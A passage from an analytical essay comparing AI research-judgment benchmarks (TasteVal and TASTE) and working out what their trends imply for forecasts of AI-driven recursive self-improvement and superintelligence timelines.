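$$\frac{\text{computing time the expert needed to reach a score}}{\text{computing time the model needed to reach it}}$$

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

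Across leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. A second measure compares the quality of the final result with the expert's, regardless of the time taken. It doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have thus become much quicker at reaching a good result, while the quality of their results has improved more slowly.

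None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so we can learn little from these tasks about invention by either group. The best experts were better than the models at judging whether an improvement was real. They began by measuring the random variation between repeated runs and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

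### Why the two results are compatible

In *TasteVal*, every experiment returned a score, so a model that chose badly could find out within hours and try something else. In *TASTE*, the model gave one verdict on a project that nobody had carried out, and that verdict was compared with a person's opinion. The *TASTE* judgment also included deciding which problem was worth solving, whereas *TasteVal* fixed the problem in advance.

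Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the visible score mattered. On four tasks, they told the models that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated, and withheld the validation data. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had seen their scores, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with experts working blind.

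Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5 often built them from public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the hidden scores poorly. A model without a checker may therefore be able to build one, but it needs judgment to build a good one.

Another of their experiments falls between the two tests. Models read the description of a proposed experiment, along with earlier results from the same run, and predicted its score. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the errors relative to the usual change in score from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.61, and random variation made an error below about 0.21 impossible. Over 1,173 experiments, the models' trend had closed half of the gap between those two figures, and it would close 90% by October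 2030 if it continued. Here a model has to judge an untried idea, as in *TASTE*, but the result eventually provides the label. Such labels could be very numerous for cheap, fast experiments but would be scarce for year-long projects.

### Better judges or transferable skills

Reinforcement learning could lead to strong performance on work without an answer key in two ways. Judges could become good enough to provide the reward, or skills learned on checkable tasks could carry over to other work, which might make better judges unnecessary.

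Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, asks where else developers can grade answers automatically, and how far progress in the graded areas will spill over into the rest. The first question depends directly on learned judges. *TASTE* is relevant to it, but only for models that were prompted, not trained, to judge. Spillover doesn't require good judges. *TasteVal* offers some support for it, since Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not yet be training directly for the skill it tests. If so, the gains would be a by-product of general progress, but the companies' training data is secret, so this is hard to confirm. *LeanPRM* is evidence against assuming that transfer is automatic, because its small model learned to solve more problems without becoming a better judge of proofs.

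Wei, whose verifier's law ties ease of training to verifiability, breaks verifiability into five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many solutions can be checked at once, the check has little noise, and it gives a graded score instead of a pass or fail. Jaffe and Sherburn designed *TasteVal* to have most of these, with low-noise, continuous scores that usually take under ten minutes. *TASTE* lacks even agreement on what a good solution is. The strong results on *TasteVal* and weak results on *TASTE* fit the law, but they don't show that the relationship is proportional, because the tests differ in too many other ways. The law also doesn't include the rate at which learned judges will make new tasks verifiable, which a forecast needs.

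Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, forecasts easy-to-verify tasks separately from other work. This assumes that learned judges, or transfer, will not soon erase the difference. The hidden-score experiment gives the assumption some support, since removing the score roughly halved both models' multipliers. But because both lost a similar proportion, the experiment gives no reason to think that progress is slower without a score. If progress is equally fast with and without a score, halving the multiplier puts models one doubling behind, or about three months at the recent pace. That estimate applies only to tasks where someone has already chosen the problem and a good solution can still be measured. On tasks like those in *TASTE*, the delay could be far longer.

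A reply on LessWrong argued that a gap between checkable and uncheckable work need not mean long timelines. This could be right even if judges improve little. Much of AI research produces measurable results, so AI systems could speed up that research and use the gains to work on the remaining gap. *TasteVal* supports the first part of this argument but contains no evidence that faster experiments would produce better judges of questions without measurable outcomes.

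### Putting research judgment into forecasting models

Jaffe and Sherburn also calculated what their trend would imply for two forecasts that express progress in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability. The compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025.

The first forecast, the AI Futures Model, allows for the possibility that better research judgment alone could make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last. With Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters, research judgment doubles about every eight points, and this feedback occurs in 51% of simulations. If judgment instead doubles every 4.6 points, the feedback occurs in 88% of simulations, and the median arrival of superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028.

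This substitution assumes that the unmeasured parts of research judgment, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as the measured part. *TASTE* is the closest available evidence, and it is evidence against this assumption. Opus 5 did about as well as the experts on the four *TasteVal* tasks used in the hidden-score experiment, but its *TASTE* score was indistinguishable from guessing. Neither result shows how fast models are improving at choosing problems, but treating the two abilities as one seems hard to justify.

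The second forecast comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues' *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), which asks when AI could keep speeding up algorithmic progress on its own. It estimates that each index point raises research effort by about 0.09 on a logarithmic scale, where self-sustaining progress would need more than 0.154. That estimate leaves out research judgment. The *TasteVal* trend adds a separate effect on the computing power used for experiments:

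$$\frac{\ln 2}{4.6} \approx 0.151 \text{ per point}$$

Only experiments directed by AI benefit, so this number has to be multiplied by their share of research spending. It can't be added directly to 0.09, because more researchers and more experiments contribute to progress differently. If AI directs all the research, Jaffe and Sherburn find that progress sustains itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better researchers. If a third of spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.

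Poor judges could therefore slow progress because people would still have to decide what to study, and the size of the slowdown would depend on how many people that takes. A small group choosing problems for thousands of AI agents might account for far less than a third of spending. Judges no better than those in *TASTE* would then constrain progress less than they first appear to.

### Patel's change of mind

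In December 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubted that reinforcement learning was leading quickly to general ability. He argued that AI companies were training models on one skill after another in purpose-built settings, whereas people learn most of a job by doing it. If that is the obstacle, better judges would let companies train models on more skills, but each skill would still need its own training. Neither *TASTE* nor *TasteVal* tests whether a model can learn a job over months, so they do little to answer this objection.

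By November 2026 Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. Mathematics, however, has answer keys and proof assistants for checking work. Learned judges contributed to some advances in prose proofs, as with DeepSeekMath-V2, but even there experts shared an exacting standard for a correct proof.

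The argument plausibly extends from mathematics to AI research, because many AI experiments also produce a clear score and *TasteVal* shows rapid gains on such work. It extends to every field only if judges get much better or transfer is broad. If transfer were already strong, newer models should be improving on *TASTE* without special training in judging proposals. The three newer models that Wang tested in November did not outscore Fable 5, although a test with 92 pairs could easily miss an improvement of several points.
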